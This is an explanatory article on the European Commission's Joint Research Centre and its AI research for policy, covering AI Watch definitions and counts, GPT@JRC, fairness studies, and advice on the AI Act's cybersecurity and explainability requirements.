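# The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and its AI research for policy

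## What is the Joint Research Centre, and how did it come to study AI?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the science department of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws and oversees their application. Its scientists study subjects as varied as crop yields, batteries and nuclear fuel, and have regularly worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. They have defined AI for the Commission's purposes, counted the organisations that develop it, studied whether AI systems treat people fairly, and advised the drafters of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. They now help the Commission apply that law to the most capable models.

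### From reactors to policy advice

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) began as a nuclear laboratory. Article 8 of the Euratom Treaty, signed in Rome in 1957, called on the Commission to establish a Joint Nuclear Research Centre. Its tasks included ensuring a uniform nuclear terminology and a standard system of measurement, according to the timeline in the JRC's *60 years of JRC Nuclear Safety and Security*. The Ispra site in northern Italy opened in 1959, and Karlsruhe in Germany, Geel in Belgium and Petten in the Netherlands followed in the early 1960s. In 1971 the Commission widened the remit to fields such as the environment, remote sensing and solar power, and the centre dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Over the following years it turned increasingly to policy support. Much of its later work on AI, like its early nuclear work, consists of defining terms and developing measures.

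Today the JRC has its headquarters in Brussels and a sixth site in Seville, where much of the AI research takes place. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation, is politically responsible for the JRC. Bernard Magenhann has been Director-General since 2025 and was acting head before that. The JRC's *Organisation* page lists almost 3,000 staff, while its *Highlights Report 2024* (2025) lists about 2,700, of whom 70% do research. The annual budget is around €600 million. Most of it comes from three EU programmes, for general research, nuclear research and the dismantling of old nuclear installations. The JRC earns the rest by working for other Commission services and for outside clients such as companies and regional authorities. Its leaflet *We do Science for Policy* puts these earnings at about €100 million.

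A Board of Governors, made up of senior representatives of the member states, advises on strategy and finances. Its remarks in the *Highlights Report* are mostly praise, but it also complains of inflation, cuts to the nuclear budget and a shrinking capacity to invest in research infrastructure.

### How a question becomes a study

A policy question can reach the JRC's scientists by several routes. The broadest is the work programme, which the Commission adopts. The current programme sets out how the JRC will support EU policymaking over three years (EU Reporter, *Commission adopts JRC work programme 2025-27*, 2025). It has 25 portfolios, including one for AI and data, and the JRC's managers discussed priorities with their main partners before finalising it. The Commission's policy departments, called directorates-general, can also pay the JRC for support, and these payments make up part of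 the €100 million in earnings.

Some of the JRC's tasks come directly from Commission strategies. The 2018 Coordinated Plan on AI, which set out joint action by the Commission and the member states, called for a service to monitor AI in Europe. The JRC built that service, AI Watch, with DG CNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy.

Officials need different things at different stages of a law. Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, they needed to know what to count as AI and how much of it Europe had. During the negotiations, they needed workable wording for terms such as "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model". With the law in force, they need technical standards and ways to test models. JRC scientists have worked on all of these, and they often publish their answers as "Science for Policy" reports.

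Such reports carry a standard disclaimer. In the JRC's first large report on AI, from 2018, it says that the scientific output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission", and it rejects responsibility for how others use the publication. If a JRC report on the AI Act proposes a threshold or a reading of a legal term, that proposal does not bind companies or courts, and the Commission may decide differently. The disclaimer also lets the scientists publish a finding before the Commission has taken a position.

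The JRC's scientists remain part of the Commission, which employs them and adopts their work programme. They have had their own framework for scientific integrity since 2020, but in-house scientists can generally choose their methods more freely than their research questions.

### The AI Act and the bodies that apply it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices and regulates much of the rest according to risk. A *high-risk AI system* is one whose purpose the Act lists as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Separate rules cover *general-purpose AI (GPAI) models*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and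 be built into many other systems. The rules are stricter for GPAI models *with systemic risk*. A model belongs to this class if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

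The AI Office, another part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It can demand information from a provider and evaluate a model, and the Commission can impose fines. The JRC has no such powers. It does research for the AI Office, including work on how to classify models with systemic risk, and the AI Office decides what to do with the results.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which, like the JRC, gives the AI Office scientific advice. The Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise, but they must be independent of AI providers and do not serve as Commission staff. Unlike the JRC, the panel has the formal power to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class.

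### The first AI research

JRC scientists used AI techniques long before they studied AI as a subject. The best-known case is Europe Media Monitor, a system that collects online news and automatically extracts names, places and topics from it, a technique known as text mining. Steinberger (2009), in *Highly Multilingual News Analysis Applications*, reported that it collected 80,000 to 100,000 articles a day in up to 43 languages. Later versions worked in up to 70 languages and combined news with social media posts to identify trends, in some cases early enough to serve as a warning. The aim was to tell public administrations what was happening in the world, and nobody was studying how such software might affect the people who relied on it.

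This expertise was scattered across the sites. The Joint Research Centre's first workshop on AI took place in Ispra, with the other sites connected online. Its objectives included identifying where the centre's researchers were already applying AI and building enough capacity to meet the Commission's demands for technical advice.

The JRC began studying how AI affects people with HUMAINT, short for "Human behaviour and machine intelligence". The project was part of the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, which works on emerging problems where science meets policy. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT* announced it as a three-year project in Seville on the impact of machine learning on human behaviour and welfare. Gómez, a professor at that university in Barcelona, is a telecommunication engineer with a doctorate in computer science. She was already known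 for algorithms that analyse music and, according to the OECD's profile *Emilia Gomez Gutiérrez*, moved from there to the social, cultural and ethical effects of AI.

Specialists in cognitive science, machine learning, human-computer interaction and economics joined the project. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, they set out at the kick-off workshop in March 2018 to draw up a roadmap on human and machine intelligence, including what would need evaluation and regulation. The three-year project became permanent. Knowledge4Policy's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, a Commission page last updated in March 2026, describes an established team that studies recommender systems, facial processing, conversational systems and automated driving, paying particular attention to fairness, transparency and human oversight.

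AI Watch started in the same year with the different task of monitoring the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. HUMAINT contributed, but AI Watch mostly produced indicators, investment estimates and comparisons of national strategies.

### What the 2018 report argued

On 4 December 2018 the JRC published its first broad report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*. Max Craglia edited it, and Gómez was among its nearly twenty authors. They justified adding to the hundreds of AI reports produced that year by pointing out that most of the others came from industry or national governments.

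They started with competition. By their count, the United States, China and Europe each had about a quarter of the world's key AI players. The United States had roughly three times as many companies as research organisations. China had about six times as many research organisations as companies, and held almost 60% of the world's AI patents. Europe had a balance of the two and was strong in science, producing more than 30% of the papers in top journals, compared with 33% for the United States.

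A count of players doesn't measure their size, and the report's other figures are less favourable to Europe. The United States had almost half of all AI start-ups and more than a third of the venture capital. The report seems to reflect this difficulty, because its summary names three leaders while its introductory chapter describes a contest largely between the United States and China.

Craglia's team concluded that Europe should aim for AI that was "human-centred, ethical, secure, and true to our core values", rather than treat AI mainly as a race. The Joint Research Centre's launch notice, *Launch of Flagship report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), put this more bluntly, placing Europe's "AI for society" between "AI for profit" and "AI for control". To support this approach, the team pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Many had opposed it while it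 was in preparation, but by 2018 other countries were taking it as a model. The team inferred that strict rules for AI could also become an asset. The inference is shaky, since one law's popularity abroad does not show that the next will help European firms, but the Commission later made a similar case for the AI Act.

The team also proposed putting the EU's Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres that help firms and public bodies adopt technology, at the heart of local networks that would pool data and build AI for local needs. They were cautious about AI's effect on jobs, finding neither theory nor evidence very conclusive. They stressed the "black box" problem, which is that people can see what goes into a machine-learning system and what comes out, but do not fully understand what happens in between. They called for better ways to evaluate AI and explain its outputs, and both became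 long-running themes of JRC research.

Other parts have dated badly. They describe AI systems as confined to narrow, well-defined tasks, and repeat a view among private-sector experts that general AI was several decades away. The GPAI models that now take up much of the JRC's attention do not fit that description.

### Into the drafting of the AI Act

In 2018 the Commission also set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, made up of outside specialists, to recommend policy and write ethical guidelines. Its 2019 guidelines named seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In 2022, according to AI Watch's timeline, JRC researchers assessed uses of facial processing against these requirements and the risk levels in the draft AI Act. JRC researchers also started from the expert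 group's definition of AI to develop their own, more measurable one.

The JRC's exchange with the OECD was mainly about terminology. The OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies, and many governments have adopted its definition of AI. The JRC helped keep the Act's terms in line with the OECD's, so that "AI system" would mean much the same inside and outside Europe. Gómez also spoke at the OECD's meetings on AI.

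*Unpacking the path to trust and excellence* (Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues, 2026) divides EU policy on AI into phases of exploration, transition and maturation. For the JRC, the transition began around the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which presented options for regulating AI. JRC researchers supplied material on terminology and risk classification for the April 2021 proposal, then advised during the negotiations between the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments. The Joint Research Centre's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) lists the concepts they helped to define: AI system, general-purpose AI, foundation model and generative AI. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, credited the researchers with "essential scientific grounding". These accounts, including Benifei's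 tribute, come from the JRC's own publications, so they are better evidence that its scientists took part than that the scientists changed the text.

A fairly small group of people appears repeatedly in this work. David Fernández Llorca, whose background is in automated driving, led *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, a paper on who must prove what when an AI system causes harm. The paper contributed to a 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive, which the Commission later withdrew. Isabelle Hupont led the study of facial processing. Josep Soler Garrido works on the technical standards that turn the Act's requirements into engineering practice. Ignacio Sanchez, at Ispra, works on the security of AI systems and helped build one for JRC staff.

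### GPT@JRC

That system is GPT@JRC, a platform that gives staff access to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. JRC scientists began a prototype right after ChatGPT appeared and launched it in mid-2023. They wanted to test the technology under their own control and to keep internal documents away from outside companies. *The Proof Is in the Eating* (De Longueville, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes how open models run on the JRC's own processors, while commercial models run in European data centres under contracts that forbid the providers from storing or reusing the data. Sensitive but unclassified documents never go to the cloud. The platform does not save chat history by default, and if a user turns it on, the history stays in their browser.

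The prototype served just over 500 people. By 2025 GPT@JRC had more than 10,000 registered users, over three times the JRC's own workforce, because the project had spread to other EU staff. De Longueville and colleagues drew their lessons from registration forms, surveys and user feedback, which are good evidence of demand and of what people tried to do with the tool but don't measure how much time it saved them. In October 2024 the Commission's digital services department released a pilot of GPT@EC, a tool for Commission staff that is based on the JRC's platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches a new general-purpose AI tool* (2024).

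## How does it define AI and measure its spread in Europe?

Before AI Watch could monitor AI, someone had to decide what to count. Official statistics group companies by industry, and AI has no industry of its own, since car makers, hospitals and banks all use it. Researchers also disagreed about what the term covered. In *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) therefore set out to write an *operational* definition, one they could use to find documents about AI.

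### From a definition to a list of keywords

The JRC team began with 55 documents from 1955 to 2019: 29 from governments and international bodies, 23 research publications and 3 market reports. Many defined AI by comparison with human intelligence, which was of limited help because human intelligence is also hard to define and measure. Four features recurred: perceiving an environment, processing information, making decisions with some autonomy, and achieving set goals. The High-Level Expert Group's definition covered all four, so the team chose it as a starting point. It broadly defines AI as human-designed software, sometimes with hardware, that pursues a complex goal by collecting data about its environment, interpreting the data and choosing the best action. Such a system may use symbolic rules or learn a numerical model.

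A definition like that can't be used to search a database, so the team divided the field into eight domains. Five form the core of AI research: reasoning, planning, learning, communication (meaning language processing) and perception (vision and sound). The other three cut across the core: integration and interaction, which includes robots and automated vehicles; AI services, such as ready-made tools sold through the cloud; and ethics and philosophy. Ethics is included, though it is not a technology, because it had become prominent in policy documents and public debate. The domains overlap, and the team did not intend them as a strict classification.

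The team then chose keywords for each domain. They searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". They identified 137 specialised journals that had published such articles and added all the other articles from those journals in the same three years. This produced 25,600 articles with 57,850 different keywords. They took the 300 most frequent keywords of each year, removed the generic ones, added terms from companies' descriptions of their business, and merged synonyms. To limit their own bias, they also ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on some 64,000 documents about research and industrial activity. Outside experts reviewed the result and found gaps, so the team added areas such as knowledge representation and AI ethics.

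Some keywords, such as "deep learning" or "face recognition", are enough on their own to mark a document as AI-related. Others, such as "classification" or "accountability", count only if a core AI term also appears. The list is now outdated, as its language-processing terms include "chatbot" and "machine translation" but not "large language model". Samoili and colleagues expected the list to age and designed the process so that others could repeat it.

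### The definition in the AI Act

The second edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, came out in October 2021, six months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. It includes the proposed legal definition in its review but keeps the Centre's own definition, because the Centre still needed one to determine what to count as AI.

The final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The expert group had written about choosing the best action towards a given goal, which suits a robot or a route planner better than a program that writes text. The Act explicitly mentions content and allows for objectives that nobody has stated. It also emphasises inference more,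 and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people.

A company must be able to tell from the Act's definition whether its product is an AI system, because legal duties depend on the answer. AI Watch used its own definition to count thousands of documents, so it could tolerate some errors. A philosophy department that publishes on AI ethics belongs in AI Watch's landscape even if it has never built an AI system. The Act still applies to a firm that sells an AI system without using any of AI Watch's keywords, although that firm can be missing from the count.

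### How a keyword search becomes a count

The JRC's counting method now covers digital technology in general, under the name DGTES (Digital Techno-Economic ecoSystem). The 2022 version has 466 keywords in 15 areas, one of which is AI. *DGTES database 2022* (De Prato, Calza and Carenini, 2026) provides the keyword list for download, so outsiders can check which terms the searches use.

The Joint Research Centre described the procedure in 2022. Analysts first turn each keyword into a query. "Chatbot" can stand alone, but "5G" might mean five grams, so they combine ambiguous words with the name of a technology area. They then run the queries on patent applications, scientific publications, conference papers, records of EU-funded projects, company descriptions and venture capital deals. Each matching document counts as one *activity*, which may be research, innovation (mostly patents) or business.

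Next, the analysts identify the organisations behind each document, which they call *players*. These are companies, universities, research institutes and public authorities. Software compares names and locations to merge duplicates and misspellings, but an organisation with offices in several cities counts as several players. Finally, the analysts link players to activities and add them up by country.

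The method covers the supply of technology but not its use. It misses trade secrets, national research funding and much of what very small firms do. The JRC warns against using it to estimate market shares or total investment.

AI Watch applied an earlier version to AI alone, and AI Watch (2021) found that firms made up 94% of all players. The AI Watch Index of the same year combined 22 indicators in five dimensions: the global landscape, industry, research and development, technology, and society. The United States led the first three dimensions, followed by China and the EU, according to SwissCore's *AI Watch Index 2021 and the EU's performance in AI*. The Joint Research Centre's *AI watch, national strategies on artificial intelligence* (2021) compared governments' plans using policy data that the JRC collected with the OECD. In a comparison that appears in ComplexDiscovery's *Content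 Assessment*, the JRC concluded that the member states were on the right track.

### China 60%, United States 12%, EU 7%

In June 2025 the JRC published *Generative AI Outlook Report* (Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025), its broadest study of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. Using DGTES data for 2009 to 2024, the report identified more than 72,000 players in over 149,000 activities. China had 60% of the players, the United States 12% (11% in the accompanying chart), the EU 7% and South Korea 6%.

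The European Commission's summary for the public, *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?*, presents the same percentages as shares of activities, while the report's text and chart give them as shares of players. In a count of players, a company that trains one of the world's best models counts the same as a company that once patented an image generator. If activities are counted instead, each patent and each paper adds one, but the model itself adds nothing unless its developer patents it, publishes on it or mentions it in a business description that matches the queries.

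Most of the activities are probably patents. Abendroth Dias and colleagues put generative AI patents at over 120,000 by 2024, which would be about four in five of the 149,000 activities if both figures count the same filings. China had 80% of the patents and the EU 2%. The EU came second to China in research publications, with 21% of the world total according to the European Commission's summary. The EU's share of generative AI is therefore 2%, 7% or 21%, depending on what one counts.

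Differences between countries in who patents AI also affect the result. In a 2021 landscape brief, the Joint Research Centre found that most AI firms in the United States and the EU had AI as their core business and held no AI patents, while the firms that patented AI alongside another core business were mostly Chinese. One AI patent is enough for a car maker or telephone company to be counted alongside specialist AI firms.

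Abendroth Dias and colleagues knew that their ranking differed from the commercial one, and wrote that the United States remained the centre of commercial innovation, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They counted only *priority* patents, the first application for each invention, so that an invention filed in several countries is counted once. This count doesn't measure the quality of the inventions. Counting supercomputers has a similar limitation. In their figures, a list of 500 AI supercomputers included slightly more than 200 in China, 134 in the United States and around 50 in the EU, but the United States was far ahead in computing power. One American machine, xAI's Colossus, had up to 200,000 AI chips, compared with 122,000 listed for the whole EU.

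The counts are more useful for describing the make-up of the field. They show, for instance, that the EU is much stronger in papers than in patents, and that Germany has a third of the EU players that file patents. They also show that owners outside the EU controlled 12% of the EU's generative AI players. Of those, American owners held about half and Chinese owners 5%.

A country can have thousands of AI players but few users, so the team had to use other data to measure adoption. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 41% of large companies used some form of AI in 2024, compared with about 21% of medium-sized and 11% of small ones. The JRC's review of 176 cases of small and medium-sized firms found only a few adopting generative AI, and these generally already had good data management and skilled staff.

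### Risks and advice in the Outlook Report

Most of the *Outlook Report* concerns the effects of generative AI. Dozens of JRC specialists wrote it, and the editors used GPT@JRC to help merge their contributions. The risks it covers include disinformation, deepfakes, copyright disputes, harm to mental health and attacks that plant false data in a model's training material. It warns that over-reliance on AI may lead students to stop thinking problems through and clinicians to lose skills they no longer practise. It also warns about training models repeatedly on AI-generated text, because they gradually lose the ability to predict rare events, and information about minorities is often among the first to degrade.

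Bias is one of the few risks the JRC has studied with its own experiment. According to the European Commission's summary, AI models making financial decisions favoured men by around 4%, a gap similar to what other studies found for models that banks use to assess risk.

The authors advised the EU to develop standard ways of evaluating models, teach people how AI works and help start-ups find capital. They also wanted it to prioritise open-source models and better connect Europe's scattered data with its AI Factories, which give researchers and firms access to computing power. On energy, they recommended smaller models and specialised hardware. In a 2024 JRC report, Kamiya and Bertoldi had estimated that EU data centres of all kinds used 45 to 65 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, roughly 2% of the EU total.

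This advice is broad. The report was written to give officials in many policy areas a common overview while the technology was changing quickly, and it was not presented as definitive research.

### Plotting maturity against generality

Counts of papers and patents also don't show whether a technology works outside the laboratory. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, tried to assess this using *technology readiness levels*, a scale that NASA introduced and the EU adapted. It runs from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the technology has been shown to work in real operation.

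A single readiness level is not very informative for an AI technology, because readiness depends heavily on the range of tasks and settings a system must handle. Speech recognition for a few fixed commands was a finished product long before software could follow any speaker in a noisy room. The team therefore drew a chart for each technology, with generality on the horizontal axis and readiness on the vertical. They used the scientific and industrial literature to define several steps of generality, assigned a readiness level to each step, and asked a panel of specialists to check the results. They did not test any systems themselves.

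The curve's shape matters as much as its height. A flat curve suggests that developers can extend a technology to harder settings without much loss of readiness, while a steep drop shows where this becomes difficult.

The first edition covered eleven technologies, including machine translation, facial recognition and self-driving cars, and discussed virtual assistants as a combination of several. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) updated these and added four: audio-visual content generation, massive multi-modal models, logistics robots, and robots for inspection and maintenance. Both editions found that only narrow technologies could reach the highest levels.

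This no longer holds for work with language, images and software. ChatGPT appeared in the same year as the second edition, and in 2025 Abendroth Dias and colleagues described general-purpose models that needed no retraining for new uses. A single model can translate, read text from a photograph and answer questions, which the charts treat as separate technologies with separate scales of generality. The charts remain useful for robots, because working in a warehouse is still a very different problem from working in an unfamiliar kitchen. For general-purpose models, JRC researchers have since looked for ways to measure generality itself.

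### From benchmarks to jobs

*Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021), by Songül Tolan and co-authors, examines which occupations AI research was most likely to affect. Earlier studies had often compared work tasks directly with what machines could do. That fails when nobody has built an AI system for the task, so Tolan's team used human abilities as an intermediate layer between tasks and AI.

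The team took 59 generic tasks from worker surveys and an occupational database. Experts then judged which of 14 cognitive abilities each task required. The abilities include comprehension, visual processing, planning, navigation and understanding other people's minds. The team also collected 328 AI *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare models, and linked each to the abilities it involves. They used how often each benchmark appeared in AI publications and news to estimate how much research went into it. An occupation has a high exposure score if its important tasks depend on abilities that attract a lot of AI research.

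For example, there may be no benchmark for a doctor reading a referral letter, but there are many for reading comprehension, and the doctor's score rises as research on those benchmarks increases.

Most exposure to AI came through abilities that deal with ideas, such as comprehension, searching for information and forming concepts. Less came through handling objects or dealing with people. Doctors and teachers therefore scored high and cleaners scored low. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in earlier automation, which mainly replaced routine work. The European Commission also cites a JRC study in which teaching was more exposed to AI than 90% of other occupations.

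The broad prediction has held up well, since generative AI has reached highly skilled office and professional work before most manual jobs. The measure behind it has held up less well because it tracks research activity rather than performance. Researchers tend to move on once models solve a benchmark, so the score can fall just as the technology becomes useful. General-purpose models also improve on many benchmarks at once, including some that few people were working on. A high score also does not distinguish a teacher who loses work to AI from one who uses it to prepare lessons.

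The JRC's AMPWork survey of workers in Spain and Germany found digital monitoring and *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign or assess work, well beyond delivery apps and other online platforms. DigComp 3.0, the 2025 edition of the JRC's framework of digital skills for citizens, includes AI competences throughout.

### Generative AI in public offices

Public administrations are among the AI users the JRC follows most closely. Its Public Sector Tech Watch, an observatory of new technology in government, tracks more than 200 uses of generative AI across Europe. The collection covers what administrations have announced or tried, so it does not show how their employees use AI day to day.

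*GenAI in EU public administrations*, published by the Joint Research Centre (JRC) in June 2026, draws on 31 interviews in eight administrations. It reports that civil servants often use commercial tools outside official channels to draft emails or summarise documents, a practice it calls "shadow AI". The interviewees valued the time saved but worried about becoming dependent on the tools, losing skills and breaking rules that nobody had made clear. Their employers had reason to worry about data protection. The interviews cannot show how common shadow AI is, but they do explain why a ban might not end it. People found the tools useful and did not always have an official alternative, such as GPT@JRC.

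For organisations, the study proposes four stages of adoption. In the *exploratory* stage, an administration mainly gains awareness of the technology. *Operational* and *transformational* stages follow, and in the final, *reflective* stage, AI extends civil servants' mental abilities under proper governance. The researchers argued that achieving wide use is no longer the main difficulty, and that administrations now need to work out which uses create value for the public. They recommended secure shared infrastructure, training and oversight bodies, and structured pilots across agencies.

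In April, *Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and colleagues, 2026) proposed a framework to help governments follow the Apply AI Strategy, which the Commission adopted in October 2025 to speed up the use of AI across the economy and the public sector. Under the framework, an administration should *anchor* its plans in EU law and principles, *adapt* its own skills and organisation, and *apply* AI where it can do the most good. Before applying AI, officials should assess what people need. Civil servants who already use chatbots without permission could tell them a good deal about those needs. Once AI is in use, officials should keep monitoring its effects and risks.

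## What has it found about trustworthy AI and the standards for it?

HUMAINT, the JRC's Seville team on AI and human behaviour, has studied whether AI treats people fairly, mostly by picking one use of AI and checking whom it treats worse. These uses have ranged from risk scores for young offenders to cameras that detect pedestrians. Other JRC researchers try to turn the AI Act's broad requirements, such as human oversight and cybersecurity, into something an engineer can build and test.

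### Predicting which young offenders will reoffend

Professionals in Catalonia's juvenile justice system assess young offenders with SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. The assessor rates a fixed list of factors that raise or lower the risk, such as earlier violence or strong family support, and then makes an overall judgement. In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) compared SAVRY with machine-learning models trained on Catalan records. They checked how well each predicted reoffending and whether its errors differed between groups.

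The models predicted reoffending slightly better than SAVRY, scoring 0.71 on a common measure of accuracy against SAVRY's 0.64. This means that in a pair of young people where only one reoffended, the models gave that person the higher risk score 71% of the time, compared with 64% for SAVRY and 50% for guessing.

SAVRY was generally fair on the three measures the team used, but the models tended to disadvantage men and foreigners. Among young people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly labelled foreigners high-risk almost twice as often as Spanish nationals. SAVRY's results also need some caution, because a coin toss would make errors at the same rate in every group too. A tool can look fair partly because it doesn't distinguish very sharply between people at high and low risk.

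In *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (2020), Miron, Tolan and colleagues found two causes, either of which could produce the disparity. The first is a difference in how often the groups in the data reoffended. If 40% of foreigners and 25% of Spanish nationals had reoffended, for example, a model trained for accuracy would tend to give foreigners higher scores, including the 60% who had not reoffended. The second is the model's use of nationality or sex, or of features that correlate with them, such as criminal history.

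The team tried methods to counter each cause. Some made the models rely less on demographics and criminal history, but none guaranteed fair outcomes. Checking which facts a model uses is therefore not enough to show that it is fair, because its errors can still affect some groups more than others.

The SAVRY comparison had only hundreds of cases in total, so the "almost twice as often" figure probably has a wide margin of error. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) covers a larger set of 4,652 juvenile records from Catalonia, with about 930 set aside for testing. Some groups were still so small that reliable statements about the model's fairness were nearly impossible.

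Gómez and her co-author Carlos Castillo concluded that anyone using such algorithms should question their results and involve justice specialists, according to Biotech Spain's *Can algorithms effectively predict if a young person will reoffend*. This advice is sensible but doesn't cover what experts should do when the model's result differs from their own judgment.

### Sixty uses of a face

HUMAINT researchers Hupont, Tolan and colleagues (2022) surveyed the whole field of facial processing in *The landscape of facial processing applications*. They reviewed the technical tasks, products and companies involved, identified the 60 most relevant applications in real-world use, and assigned each one a risk level under the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

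They had to classify applications rather than algorithms because the Act's rules depend on a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or pick a person out of a crowd. The proposal barely regulated the first use but, with some exceptions, banned police from doing the second live in public places.

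Emotion recognition raised the same difficulty. *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (2022) gives the example of tools that detect a person's emotional state, which the proposal classed as high-risk when used by police or border authorities. For other uses, the proposal mostly required that people be informed. The paper proposes a standard type of diagram to describe who uses a system, on whom and for what, so that a provider and an authority can agree on its risk level.

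The 2022 map is out of date because legislators changed the risk levels. The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists a ban on indiscriminately scraping the internet or security-camera footage to build face databases. The method still works, since anyone can classify the same 60 applications under the new rules.

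### Pedestrians whom the data leave out

An automated car has to detect everyone on the road, and its software learns to do this from large collections of labelled street images. The labels usually mark where a person is but not, for example, whether the person is a child. Without that information, nobody can check whether the software detects children as reliably as adults.

In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues built a labelling tool and used it to record protected attributes of road users, such as age, in some of the most commonly used datasets. They also measured how often annotators agreed, since it can be hard to judge the age of a small figure in the distance. Diversity was very low for most attributes. Children, wheelchair users and people on personal mobility vehicles such as scooters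 were "extremely underrepresented".

This matters for both training and testing. Software trained on few images of wheelchairs may not learn to recognise them. If a test set contains only 20 wheelchair users, missing one more of them raises the error rate by five percentage points, so the result is little evidence of safety. The study shows that a good average score on these datasets is weak evidence that a vehicle will detect a child. It does not show how often any vehicle fails to do so, because the team measured only the datasets.

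The AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative. But the EU approves cars under separate vehicle legislation, so the Act leaves it to later rules under that legislation to take its requirements into account.

A 2022 JRC report examined AI and the rights of the child. Its researchers reviewed work on conversational agents, recommender systems and robots for children, and held two workshops with young people and three with experts and policymakers (JRC 2022, abstract). Their main recommendation was that researchers, policymakers and industry should involve children and their carers when designing policies and initiatives on AI, according to the JRC's *Examining artificial intelligence technologies through the lens of children's rights* (2022). Involving children early could reveal needs that no dataset records, but the recommendation doesn't specify how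 much weight a company must give to children's views.

### How a finding becomes a requirement

None of this research binds a company by itself. Cybersecurity illustrates the steps between research and a binding requirement. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity but does not specify what a provider must do to achieve it.

The JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) explains that the Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. A trained model is an essential component of that system, but isn't a system on its own. The rest may include databases, user interfaces, servers and the people who operate them.

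AI models have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Attackers can plant false examples in a model's training data (*data poisoning*), alter an input so that the model misreads it (*evasion*), or extract confidential information from the model. Researchers know of no complete defence against some of these attacks, so nobody could comply with a law that required an invulnerable model.

A provider has more options at system level. For example, the provider of software that checks scanned identity documents may be unable to make the model immune to doctored images, but can restrict who submits scans, compare each document with a register, log unusual requests and send doubtful cases to a person. Conversely, a well-defended model gives little protection if an intruder can change its output in the database.

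In 2024 the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* applied this reasoning in its advice to the drafters of the technical standards. It recommended that they require a security risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, set security goals mainly for the whole system, and specify how to verify those goals through testing. If the drafters adopt a standard along these lines and the Commission accepts it, providers can use it to demonstrate compliance, though they could still choose another way to comply.

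### Explanations as a form of oversight

JRC researchers applied similar reasoning to explainable AI, a group of techniques for showing why a model produced a given output. In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) concluded that the Commission's proposal for the Act neither banned "black box" models nor required explanation techniques, which still had serious technical limits. The proposal relied on documentation and human oversight to deal with opacity. Some observers had expected it to force companies to replace black boxes with transparent models.

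An explanation can still help the person overseeing an AI system. The Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly. For a high-risk system, this may mean showing them which features of a case influenced its score. But a warning about situations where the system performs badly, a clear button to override it, or training may help more. The 2024 JRC brief lists all these kinds of measures and recommends testing whether the chosen ones work, with real people where necessary.

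*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) goes somewhat further, arguing that providers of high-risk systems would often need explanations of individual outputs in practice, both for oversight and so that people could contest a result. The disagreement is fairly small, since neither paper says the proposal expressly requires providers to use explanation techniques. The final Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role from the organisation that made the decision. This is different from explaining how the model works internally.

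### Who writes the standards

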